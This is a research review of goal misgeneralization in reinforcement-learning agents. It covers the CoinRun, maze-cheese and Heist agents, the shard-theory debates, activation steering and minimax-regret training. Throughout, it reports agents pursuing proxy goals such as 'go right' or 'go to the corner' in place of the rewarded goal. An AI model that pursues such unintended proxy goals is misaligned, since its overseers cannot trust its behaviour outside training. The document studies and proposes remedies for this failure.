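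The missing review matters because Turner, when asked how the project bore on shard theory, replied that a careful answer would probably depend on the predictions recorded in advance. The forecasts that the team did publish in March concern whether vector subtraction would work on other systems. Turner had a hunch before the project's most striking experiment, which moved the mouse by changing a single activation, but recorded no prediction.

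The published results still allow a rough score.

| Statement | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An edit can cut cheese-finding by 90% and largely spare arrivals at the corner | 50–70% | Probably true |
| An edit can cut it by 99% on the same terms | 25–60% | Not shown |
| Simple probes halfway through the network can locate the cheese with over 70% accuracy | 60–80% | No published result, but likely |
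| The team will conclude that the policy combines a cheese sub-policy and a corner sub-policy | 60–85% | Broadly true |
| Under 10% of the original computation can produce a pure cheese-seeker | 0.001–85% | No published result |
| In 75% of mazes, editing 0.1% of activations can send the agent to a range of places | 10–62% | Not shown |
| Some influences on decisions are stored in an obviously interpretable way | 15–99% | True |
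| Editing the agent's goals can leave its maze-solving skill intact | 12–80% | Disputed |
| The actor prefers the critic's highest-rated move at 95% or more of decision squares | 15–65% | No published result |

The first outcome needs a qualification. Subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese by 96%, but the statement was about how often the mouse gets the cheese. TurnTrout had also excluded trivial edits, such as swapping in activations from the same maze with its cheese at the top right. Subtracting the vector works much like hiding the cheese, so a strict judge might exclude it as trivial too.

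On the question about interpretable influences, one reader gave a probability of 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, but 15% if the influence had to appear just before the network chose its action. The same reader gave 12% to separating goals from skill if the edit had to do more than change where the network detected the cheese. These answers anticipated the later argument over whether channel 55 encodes a motivation or a location.

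Another reader was 75% confident that the team would find no easy edit to send the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right corner of very large mazes at least a third of the time. The team roughly guessed that its edits would succeed more often than that for the top left and less often for the bottom right, which would make the forecast half right.

The questions about distances are easier to score. One reader gave a probability for each of the ten distances, and for the claim that path length matters only because a longer walk leaves more room for random mistakes. Judged by the team's regressions and edited mazes, eight of the eleven answers were on the right side of 50%. The three misses all concerned the cheese's distance from the corner or from the historical cheese region. The reader can hardly be blamed for them, because the straight-line distances to the corner and to the region are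 so alike that the other features in the regression predict 99% of the variation in each. The data therefore can't show the effect of either distance with the other held fixed.

### Results that rivals also expected

The reader with eight good answers out of eleven explained them by saying that the network would first have learned a habit of going up and to the right. Another wrote that the simplest algorithm was to go right in general and to navigate to the cheese when near it. This reader gave the statement about two sub-policies a 65% probability because that seemed to be what "must obviously be going on". Neither argument depends on shard theory's account of how reinforcement builds values.

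A calculation with made-up numbers shows why such agreement matters. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to three views of the network, then learns that the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies each view's weight by the probability of that result if the view is true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%.

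| View (all figures illustrative) | Weight before | Probability it gave to mixed behaviour | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | 33% | 0.9 | 53% |
| Simple habits that suit a convolutional network | 33% | 0.7 | 41% |
| A single learned goal | 33% | 0.1 | 6% |

The single-goal view loses most of its probability, and shard theory gains a good deal. But the simple-habits view also gains, so the odds of shard theory against it have moved only from 1:1 to 9:7. Reaching 10:1 would take about nine independent results of this strength.

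The readers' forecasts were not fully independent of shard theory, which would make the rival views look better than they deserve. TurnTrout mentioned the theory in the title, and the list described one sub-policy for the cheese and one for the corner. The reader who argued from simplicity had also talked to the team. A fairer test would have put questions that didn't suggest the answer to people who had never heard of shards.

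### Did training select for reward?

Turner also used the 5 by 5 network to argue against the strict selection view, which holds that inductive bias only breaks ties between policies that maximize reward. When the cheese was always in the corner square, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" earned the same reward, so inductive bias could select either. When the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region, there was no tie, because a mouse that had reached the region still had to find the cheese. Turner concluded that the mouse's mixed behaviour refuted the most confident versions of the view, although one reader doubted that anyone held them.

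A larger problem with the argument is that reward acts on whole policies. The team's October discussion of its results treats the cheese and the corner as separate goals, and going to the corner would not by itself maximize reward. But the complete policy found the cheese almost every time in mazes like those from training, and a heat map in the discussion of the March post shows a perfect record when the cheese lies in its usual region. The policy fails only in mazes that were not used in training. To refute even the strict view, Turner would have to show that training missed a policy that would have earned noticeably more reward, but a pure cheese-seeker would have saved only a few steps per level.

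Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who summarized and criticized shard theory in December 2022, defended a milder claim about selection. He argued that as an agent trains on more kinds of task, fewer proxies correlate with reward in all of them, so training should weed out agents that pursue imperfect proxies. Steven Byrnes, whose account of the brain influenced shard theory, objected that programmers also shape the outcome, because they will change the training if they see an agent exploiting its reward. He added that no real training run continues until it has found every better strategy. Chan answered that programmers who stop training when a second measure looks good are in effect selecting for both measures.

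In the other maze networks, selection greatly weakened the proxy but did not quite remove it, which gives each side some support. Agents trained with wider cheese regions found the cheese more often, as Chan's argument implies. But Turner found a few videos in which even the agent trained on a 15 by 15 region left the cheese behind, though that region covers nearly every square in many mazes.

### One rule instead of two goals

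A sceptic might say that the network has learned one conditional rule: head up and to the right, and take any cheese that is near. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right, so it was at most four squares across and four down from the corner square, or 5.7 squares in a straight line. A mouse that went to the corner and took any cheese within six squares would therefore have found it every time.

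The simplest versions of the rule don't fit the mouse's behaviour in the test mazes. The mouse found the cheese in 71.4% of mazes where the cheese lay outside the top-right region and off the route there, which would have been impossible if it always went to that region before looking for cheese. A rule that it goes for cheese within a fixed radius fits better, but in one of the team's examples the mouse was three squares from the cheese and still went to the corner. It also made longer detours for cheese near the top right than for cheese elsewhere, so the radius would have to grow towards the corner.

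The rule then becomes "head up and to the right, and take nearby cheese, where cheese closer to the top right can be farther from the mouse and still count as nearby". In shard theory's terms, a corner shard competes with a cheese shard that activates more strongly near the top right. The two descriptions predict the same moves in every maze, so we can't choose between them by counting where the mouse went.

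Further training could help distinguish two shards from a single rule. If the network has two shards, punishing it for going to the corner could weaken one without changing the other, whereas with a single rule, the same training might also disturb its pursuit of cheese. The published studies of this network include no such test. The closest experiment edited the network's activations, which separated the cheese signal from the rest but did not show that a separate corner goal could be removed.

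In some mazes the mouse settled well below the top-right corner, which neither description explains without an added condition. The team answered that the agent's goals are richer than "get cheese" and "go to the top right". That may be true, but if a goal can be added for each exception, the account fits more mazes and becomes less useful for predicting what the mouse will do in a new one.

### Can a utility function fit the choices?

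A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and an agent that maximizes one makes trade-offs at consistent prices. The simplest candidate here gives a fixed value C to the cheese and a fixed value T to the corner, and discounts each by a factor γ for every step of the way. If the cheese is a steps from the decision square and the corner is b steps away, the mouse should choose the cheese when

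γᵃ × C > γᵇ × T

which is the same as

a − b < ln(C / T) ÷ ln(1 / γ)

With the discount factor of 0.999 that CoinRun's designers used, cheese worth 1% more than the corner would justify about 10 extra steps, and cheese worth 10% more would justify about 95. The network would make the mixed choices seen in the test mazes only if the two values were very close or if it discounted more steeply than its trainers did.

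Turner's team thought that the effect of straight-line distance ruled this model out, because discounting depends only on the number of steps. That evidence is weak, but the effect of distance from the corner is much harder to explain with the model. If the decision square and the cheese are both farther from the corner, but the path between them stays the same length, the corner usually takes more steps to reach. Its discounted value then falls, so the mouse should choose the cheese more often. In the regressions, the mouse chose the cheese less often, and this was by far the strongest effect.

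An obvious repair is to let the value of cheese depend on where it lies, with more for cheese near the top right. The team was sceptical of such models but said they deserved a fair trial. In one sense it had already built one. If an agent chooses between two options at random, with odds that depend on the difference in their utilities, then

log( p / (1 − p) ) = U(cheese) − U(corner)

where p is the probability of choosing the cheese. The left-hand side is what the team's logistic regression predicts, so its weighted sum of three distances can serve as the difference on the right. A utility function can therefore fit the choices as well as the regression does, with 82.4% accuracy. The price is that it values the same cheese differently in different mazes, for reasons that have nothing to do with cheese. The team suspected that shards would describe this more compactly.

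It also suggested that the mouse is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that its priorities change as it moves through a maze where nothing else has changed. With each step from the decision square towards the cheese, a falls by one and b rises by one, which strengthens the case for the cheese. An agent with fixed values and steady discounting should therefore never turn back, apart from random slips. If the mouse regularly set off towards the cheese and then reversed, no fixed pair of values could explain its route. One reader of TurnTrout's questions predicted something like this, with the mouse stuck between the cheese and the top-right region.

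The statistics can't settle the matter because they describe only one choice per maze. The team's arrow maps, which show the policy's preferred move from every square, would be more informative, but the team left that analysis for later. Even a clear reversal would not show that the policy has shards. A mouse that wanted only cheese but judged distance in a straight line might also turn round when a winding path to the cheese first led away from it.

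For comparison, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, with either one target throughout or two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Training had not required the agents to rank objects. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, using the same formula as above, so that 24 scores summarised 276 preferences. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted the object reached first more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

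These agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, much as a utility function would require. But each preference is an average over 100 episodes, so the effects of distance and position largely cancel out. An agent could prefer a red cross to a blue ring overall and still go to whichever was nearer in most mazes. A network may therefore look like a utility maximizer when its choices are averaged, even if its behavior at a single junction looks like that of a set of shards.

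### Is the network too weak to tell?

A critic of the team's statistical analysis argued that the maze network is too weak to provide much evidence about smarter agents. The critic predicted that as agents improve, "it wants the cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than any list of shards, at or below human-level ability. Another commenter blamed the training task more than the size of the network.

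Turner replied that the network was very capable at its task, and doubted that anyone would have called it too weak before seeing the results. Turner also rejected the contrast between shards and planning, arguing that an agent made of shards can choose actions by their expected consequences. The only difference from a utility maximizer, in this view, is that it doesn't search for whatever best serves one fixed objective. Turner offered to bet that shards describe even the language model GPT-4 better than a single objective does, and thought the same was true of people.

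The critic had also asked whether a larger network could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm. Turner thought this was basically ruled out without considerable changes to the architecture, because a deep convolutional network has trouble representing search. If so, the objection partly stands, because the agent's failure to search for the best route to a fixed goal is weak evidence about agents that can search. Researchers have since found game-playing networks that learn to plan.

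The two also disagreed about how changes to the training levels would affect the agent. The critic expected that a small change, such as placing the cheese in either the top-right or the bottom-right corner region, would produce an agent that nearly always found it. Turner expected many small changes to preserve the mixed behaviour, but agreed that scattering 25 possible cheese squares across the whole maze might well produce a general cheese-seeker. Both, however, thought that the agent's odd goals came from the odd position of the cheese in training.

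### A bet on DreamerV3

The critic proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes, with cheese in the same 5 by 5 region, and testing how often it found cheese placed elsewhere. DreamerV3 is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a world model to predict what will happen next and an actor to choose moves. The actor receives the world model's summary of the situation but does not search through possible futures before it moves.

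| Result in the test mazes | The critic | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in more than 90% | Would bet on it at even odds | Would be somewhat surprised |
| Cheese in more than 99% | Would bet on it at odds implying 20% | Would be very surprised |

For comparison, the 5 by 5 network found the cheese in 69.1% of the mazes in the March analysis. The critic offered a small bounty to anyone who ran the experiment, and Turner offered to study the algorithm and give odds if the disagreement seemed large enough. Nobody seems to have published a result.

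The bet would have tested the claim that better algorithms produce simpler goals, but it was a poor test of shard theory. Turner said that neither outcome would be strong evidence for or against the theory as applied to language models, since those models improve mainly through more data and parameters. A high score would also have been hard to interpret, because DreamerV3 might have learned a single goal, or its world model might only have made cheese easier to recognize and reach from anywhere.

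### What would count against shard theory?

Three months before the maze project's results came out, Chan suggested something similar, that researchers try to identify shards inside small agents such as those of Langosco and colleagues. But Chan also pointed out that shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, and the maze project did not supply either.

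The later forum discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* reproduces Chan's list of the theory's nine main theses. The maze agents are relevant to four of them.

| Thesis | Evidence from maze agents |
|---|---|
| Agents consist of influences that contexts activate | Choices depend on context, but one conditional rule would fit them too |
| Reward is a poor guide to what the agent pursues | Supported outside the training levels |
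| Values depend heavily on the path of training and little on architecture | Ten random seeds led to the same behaviour, all with one architecture |
| Trainers can reliably shape values through the reward schedule | Wider cheese regions produced more cheese-seeking |

Brown and Young found that reversing the order of two training goals could significantly change an agent's final preferences. This supports the third thesis, that preferences depend on the path of training, although their agents learned from a sequence of tasks and the cheese agents from one. The remaining theses concern world models, bids to a planner, power struggles between shards, human values, and the alignment of advanced AI. Experiments on a small network without memory can hardly test any of them.

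Evidence that the maze agent learned several goals also doesn't favour shard theory over its critics' views. Nate Soares, who criticised Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds, too expected training to leave an agent with many loosely related goals, such as a liking for glittering things or for being near diamonds. He objected that a more intelligent agent would notice conflicts among its goals and resolve them, and that small differences in how it did so could decide what it ended up wanting. The maze mouse never reflects on its goals, so its behaviour fits Turner's view and Soares's equally well.

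Another critic complained that shard theory only restates the common assumption that neural networks are collections of heuristics, and doesn't address the important question of how such a collection becomes a rational agent. Turner answered that people who talk about heuristics usually mean a set of shallow statistical tricks, whereas shards interlock and gradually build up intelligence. The maze results show influences that combine to choose a direction, but not how more capable decision-making grows out of them, so they don't test this difference.

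One participant in the forum discussion thought that shard theory describes current networks fairly well, but that more intelligent and reflective systems would by default become maximizers. Another was unsure whether this would contradict the theory, because one of Chan's nine theses is that the more agentic shards will seize power. A stronger maze agent with several goals would support the thesis about context, but if the agent sought only cheese, a defender could say that the cheese shard had won. To rule out one of these outcomes, the theory would have to predict, before training, which shard would win and at what level of ability.

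## 2022–2026: which proxy an agent learns and how training changes it

Shah and colleagues pointed out that the concept of goal misgeneralization implies only that training can produce either the intended goal or a mistaken one. It gives no rule for predicting from an agent's training which goal the agent will learn. That depends on inductive bias and on chance, such as the random weights the network starts with. Several later experiments measured how much chance matters, and others tried to make the intended goal more likely.

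### Yellow, or bright in one channel?

The maze agent that had trained on a yellow line went for a yellow gem rather than a red line in 89% of trials, which suggested that agents prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and found a flaw in it. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent. The shrinking erased the line in about half of 100 sampled levels and the gem in about a fifth, so the agent often could not see both objects. Still, an agent that went to the line whenever it was visible would have reached the gem first in only about half of the trials, so the preference was probably real but weaker than the 89% figure suggested.

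They then built a simpler game. Every maze was 5 by 5 squares and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours and made sure the agent could see the shapes. A training run took 40 minutes on a graphics chip instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents.

The researchers measured skill and preference separately. Skill was the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for random moves. Preference was how often the agent reached a given object first in 1,000 test levels. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

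The first 100 agents all trained on a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting weights and training levels. In the tests, each agent chose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour.

| Line offered against the yellow gem | What the 100 agents did |
|---|---|
| Red | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green | Many preferred the line and others the gem |
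| Blue | Some agents lost much of their skill |

Neither a preference for colour nor a preference for shape explains why a green line attracts so many more agents than a red one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that the difference comes from how the image encodes colour. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line in the red channel, the green channel or both, and all of these earn the same reward. An agent that relies on the red channel barely detects a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green channel detects both objects and presumably picks the line by its shape. Both agents may have learned to look for a bright line in a single channel, even though an observer would say that one prefers colour and the other shape.

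The background textures are not equally bright in the three color channels, which could explain why red and green lines gave different results. When the researchers trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds, the two results were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem to a red line. Across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second, so the channel explanation is good but incomplete. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about both colour and shape.

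A different batch of agents did not fit the explanation. They trained on a red line against black, which is visible only in the red channel, and then chose between a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects are equally bright in that channel, so the agents should have chosen by shape and gone to the line. But they split roughly evenly between the two, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not say why. In other tests these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls. The green in a yellow line might have had the same effect.

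### Equal skill and different goals

Most of the agents that had different preferences about the green line were equally good at getting around the maze. A developer who checked one agent's score on new levels with a yellow line could not have told which preference it had. Training it again with another seed could have reversed the preference without changing the score.

Researchers found rarer differences in a batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, which is visible in all three color channels. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Another did worse than an agent moving at random whenever both objects were pure red, green or blue lines.

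By contrast, all ten seeds in Langosco and colleagues' experiments led to the same behaviour. The two findings are compatible. Moving right is much easier to learn than finding a coin, so inductive bias favours it in nearly every run. The red and green channels are about equally useful for finding a yellow line, so small random differences early in training can determine which one the agent uses. Ten runs are also too few to reveal rare outcomes. If one agent in 500 has an unusual goal, there is only a 2% chance that any of the ten runs will produce one.

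Ramanauskas and Şimşek warned that their maze may not be varied enough for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully. Pure colours are also rare in photographs, so a preference for one channel may matter less outside games.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Even if chance plays a role, an agent's preferences may be predictable from its training if the same training tends to produce similar preferences. Brown and Young tried to predict the preferences of 298 maze agents from their training alone. The original 108 had trained without a second, worthless object in the maze, and the agents added later had trained with one.

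Shape influenced these agents more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. In the original maze result, colour mattered more than shape, but that experiment used a different network, and its objects were only two or three pixels across in the agents' pictures, compared with 16 here. Which feature has more influence evidently depends on the network and on how the game draws its objects.

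Their model gives each object a value

v = φ · S w

Here φ lists the object's features, such as "red" and "cross", and w is a list of ten numbers that represent what the agent has learned to value. The matrix S determines how fast each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others. If the object is alone in the maze, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Simulated training adjusts w to make the agent more likely to reach its goal, and stops when the goal's value reaches a fixed level. A second stage of training starts from the final w of the first stage.

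With Brown and Young's fitted parameters and all values starting at zero, full training on a red cross raises its value to 1.43. The value of a blue cross rises to 0.90 and that of a red ring to 0.35, because the cross shape gains more value than the colour red. If the agent then has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the model predicts that it will reach the cross first about 63% of the time.

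The model also explains why an old goal can limit what an agent learns about a new one. Suppose the agent then trains on the red ring. The ring already has some value because it is red, so training needs to add less before the value reaches its limit, and the ring shape gains less than it would have in a fresh agent. Brown and Young saw this in their real agents, where a feature shared by two goals became stronger and the new feature gained much less. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal conditioning "blocking".

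The model used the same 57 fitted parameters for all the agents. Among pairs of objects where an agent had a clear preference, it predicted the right object in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% after leaving out the episodes in which the agent reached neither. These figures include agents used to fit the model, but its average error was only about 1% higher on agents it had not been fitted to. A version that used only the last stage of training got 77.28% and 71.69%, so earlier goals clearly affected the agents' preferences. A version given both goals but not their order did almost as well as the full model. Reversing the order changed some agents a good deal, but order explained little of the overall variation.

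These agents' training history predicts their preferences fairly well. But Brown and Young trained only one agent on each sequence of goals, and the colour study shows that another seed can give a different result, so some of the model's errors may be due to chance that the training history can't predict.

### Spreading the coins out

If training history shapes the goal, a designer can try to change it by changing the training levels. Shah and colleagues did this when they replicated the CoinRun experiment. They used a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and trained on almost 100 million levels instead of 100,000. In some runs they placed the coin at random within the last part of the level. When that part was the rightmost 20%, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

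This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where agents kept heading for the top right even after training with cheese spread over quite a large region, but the two tests differ. A CoinRun character starts at the far left, so the coin is always to its right, and an agent that goes right and takes any coin it meets will succeed wherever the coin lies. In the maze, the cheese may be in the opposite direction from the corner, so an agent heading for the corner can miss it. The CoinRun agent may have learned to seek coins, but it could pass the test without unlearning "go right".

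Shah and colleagues also found a case where training lacked variety because the episodes were too short. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields, which earn no reward themselves, to protect itself from monsters. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and then played for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps also experienced the period without monsters, and they behaved almost the same as agents trained on the full 200.

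Both remedies worked because the experimenters knew what to vary. Shah and colleagues recognised that knowing this is the main difficulty, since a designer has to anticipate every kind of variation that will matter later.

### Two guesses at the reward

Armstrong and colleagues took another approach, in which the system itself proposes what the reward might have meant. Their method, called ACE, needs pictures from the new levels but no rewards from them. It works in five steps:

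1. The agent trains on ordinary CoinRun levels and records which situations earned reward.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly by moving right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 time steps of each.
3. The algorithm compares the new pictures with the old ones and produces two possible reward functions. In this case, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
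4. A person looks at one typical high-scoring picture for each function and chooses between them.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

ACE is proprietary, so its details are not public. Related methods train several predictors that all fit the labelled examples, and penalize them for giving the same answers on unlabelled ones. In CoinRun, a predictor for "coin" and a predictor for "right-hand end" give the same answers on every training level. They can differ only when the coin is somewhere else, so the unlabelled test levels are essential.

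The agent got the coin in 71.70% of new levels, compared with 59.13% after ordinary training. It turned back for the coin in the kind of position where the ordinary agent had jumped against the end wall. An agent trained without the human choice, which tried to satisfy both reward functions equally, got the coin in 65.42% of new levels, so the human choice accounted for about half of the improvement.

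Armstrong and colleagues don't report a score for an agent trained on the new levels with the true reward, so the remaining failures could come from a poor guess at the reward or from too little training. The method also relies on a person recognizing the right goal in a picture, which is easy when the candidates are a coin and a wall but harder when they are two mixtures of features without names.

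### Average reward and worst-case regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If levels that separate the goal from the proxy are rare in that mix, failing them hardly affects the average. The alternative is to judge a policy by its regret:

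regret in a level = best possible return in that level − the policy's return there

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible.

Suppose that cheese is worth 1 point and lies in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training levels. The comparison of three policies below uses invented numbers and no discounting.

| Policy | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Average in training | Largest regret |
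|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, but fails 5% of the time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Always gets the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The corner policy's average return is higher than the clumsy cheese-seeker's and almost as high as the perfect cheese-seeker's, but its maximum regret is the highest of the three.

An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep supplying levels where the cheese is away from the corner until the agent stops ignoring it.

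Regret is the best possible return minus the agent's return, so an impossible level has no regret, because no policy could do better. This matters because when the researchers had the adversary look for low returns instead, typically about 80% of its levels were impossible, compared with 18% of ordinary generated levels. The agents then failed even in mazes with cheese in the corner.

### What the theorems require

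One of the paper's two results concerns when a trained policy can end up pursuing the proxy. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Training is never perfect, so suppose it finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that policy may pursue the proxy perfectly. Even if such a policy fails every distinguishing level, it loses at most α on average, which is within the permitted error. The theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it shows that this failure is possible, not that it is likely.

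With minimax regret training, a policy within ε of the optimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, because a perfect policy would have zero regret everywhere. Its return after training is therefore within ε of the best possible, whatever the mix of levels.

This guarantee requires an adversary that can choose the kinds of level the agent will face later, and a reward that is correct in those levels. It is weaker if the agent can't see everything relevant about the level. Training must also come close to the minimax optimum, which is the hardest condition to meet. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee in proportion to its error.

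### Results in grid worlds

The researchers tested the idea in three games set in mazes of 13 by 13 squares. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the proxy was to go to the dish. The third was a version of the key game. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, about 10% of the levels had to be distinguishing levels to avoid the failure in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The 2% that greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

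They compared this with two kinds of adversary. The first stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and replays them. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, only about four of the first 4,096 will be, but those four stay in the store while the agent masters the others. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, so it can turn one useful level into many similar ones.

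In the corner game, every version of the method worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact maximum return for each level, and it then largely avoided the failure in all three games, even with only 0.001% distinguishing levels. In the dish game, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most of the regret methods achieved in 200 million, although those methods took about twice as long per training run.

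The exact best return is rarely available outside small games, so the practical version estimates it from the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The estimate fails when the agent never does well by chance, because its best past score is then low and its regret looks small. In the key game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

Regret-based training failed when no training level was distinguishing and the adversary's edits could not create one. When the edits could move the cheese freely, ACCEL succeeded even without distinguishing levels in the original mix, but someone must still decide to let edits move the cheese. Maps of performance by cheese position also showed that some agents still failed at certain positions after regret-based training.

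*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) addresses the problem of estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments, because it requires the optimal policy. It instead selects levels by "learnability", which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This could work poorly against a well-established proxy, because an agent that always ignores the cheese never solves the levels that would correct it, so the method would not favour those levels.

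### Are the proxies legible only by design?

A sceptic could argue that the proxies "right", "corner" and "yellow" are easy to name more because of how the experiments were designed than because of what the agents learned. The experimenters chose two features that people can see, made them coincide in training and then separated them. Whatever the agent had learned, its behaviour was likely to look like a preference for one of the two.

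The dish game supports this argument. The agent's input had one channel for the position of the cheese and six identical channels for the dish. The researchers added the copies to produce a clearer failure. With only one channel for the dish, even ordinary training was fairly robust. They therefore chose the proxy and also made it easier to learn. But the result shows that making a feature more prominent can predictably make it the proxy.

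The colour study provides stronger support. "Yellow" seemed a good description of the agents' goal until the researchers offered them a green line. The better description involved colour channels that people don't consciously see. Even with that description, the researchers could not explain the agents trained on a red line, although they had simplified the game for the study.

Brown and Young's success is also partly due to their design, since they built their objects from colours and shapes and gave their model those same features. To measure what these features leave out, they gave every object its own score for each agent, which reduced the model's error as far as any fixed set of scores could. Scores made by adding up values for colours and shapes achieved 88% of that reduction, so the designers' features describe most, but not all, of what these agents preferred.

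Failures that nobody designed an environment to produce count against the argument. Shah and colleagues describe one in an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, often alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order replaced the expert, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. "Follow the partner" is as easy to name as "go right". But people notice failures they can describe, so a list of known cases will overrepresent them.

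A fairer test would start from features that nobody had picked as likely proxies. Shah and colleagues suggested varying features that stayed fixed in training and counting how many of them cause goal misgeneralization. A regret-based adversary could help find such features, because it can find levels where an agent fails before anyone knows why. If people could then describe what those levels had in common and use that description to predict the agent's behaviour in new levels, the sceptic's argument would be much weaker. The argument would be stronger if the agent kept its skill in those levels but no short description predicted where it went.

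## 2024–2026: game agents with several targets and agents that plan

The 5 by 5 maze network had only one kind of object to look for, so perhaps unsurprisingly, some of its channels tracked the cheese. An agent that must collect several objects is a harder test of shard theory's claim that each goal consists of circuits an experimenter can alter separately. A researcher at the University of Cape Town studied such an agent for a master's thesis, using Heist, the Procgen game with keys, locks and a gem. Other researchers found that networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban plan ahead, which nobody had shown for the maze network.

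### Four targets in a fixed order

A full Heist level has a blue, a green and a red key, and the agent must collect them in that order to reach the gem. Some levels have fewer keys or none. The researcher used a network with five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network, so that there would be less to analyse, and trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. Its average reward reached 9.99 out of 10.

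The researcher then removed the locks, so the agent could go straight to the gem. It still took the blue key first about 93% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if it had chosen at random among the four objects. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' key game also kept collecting keys they didn't need.

### One set of channels for every target

To see how the network represents its target, the researcher put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with one object at the end of an arm. At each step of the walk, the network processed four versions of the picture that were identical except for the object, which was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem.

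The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. For example, a channel might average −8 with the blue key in the picture and −6 with the green one, and keep roughly that gap for the whole walk. In two of the later convolutional layers, these averages rose and fell almost identically for every object, with mean correlations of 0.956 and 0.931. If each target had a separate circuit, some channels might have responded to the blue key and others to the gem.

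A single channel can mix several meanings, so the researcher trained sparse autoencoders to separate them. These are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The agent performed almost as well with the rewritten activations, but the new features did not specialise in particular objects either.

The network's first layer has separate channels for each object. Five detect blue keys, five detect red keys and three detect the gem, each with more than 90% accuracy. Deeper in the network, these detections feed into a shared code for the current target.

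### Redirecting the agent with one number

If the strength of the activations encodes the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change the target. The researcher tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm.

| Layer edited | Number added to every activation | Object the agent collected |
|---|---|---|
| Late (conv4a) | 0 | Blue key, 93% |
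| Late (conv4a) | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Late (conv4a) | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| Early (conv2a) | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Early (conv2a) | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |

The agent could still navigate, but it more often collected nothing when the offsets were extreme. The best offset in the first layer sent it to the gem 50% of the time.

The researcher thinks strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that spot jump to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of a level to −0.8 near the end. Adding a positive number everywhere makes the layer look as it does later in a level, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next.

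This explains the green key but not the red one. A negative offset should make the level look as if it had just begun, and the researcher could not explain why it led the agent to the red key. In the early layer, a positive offset led the agent to the red key. The researcher acknowledged that it is hard to predict which number will produce which target.

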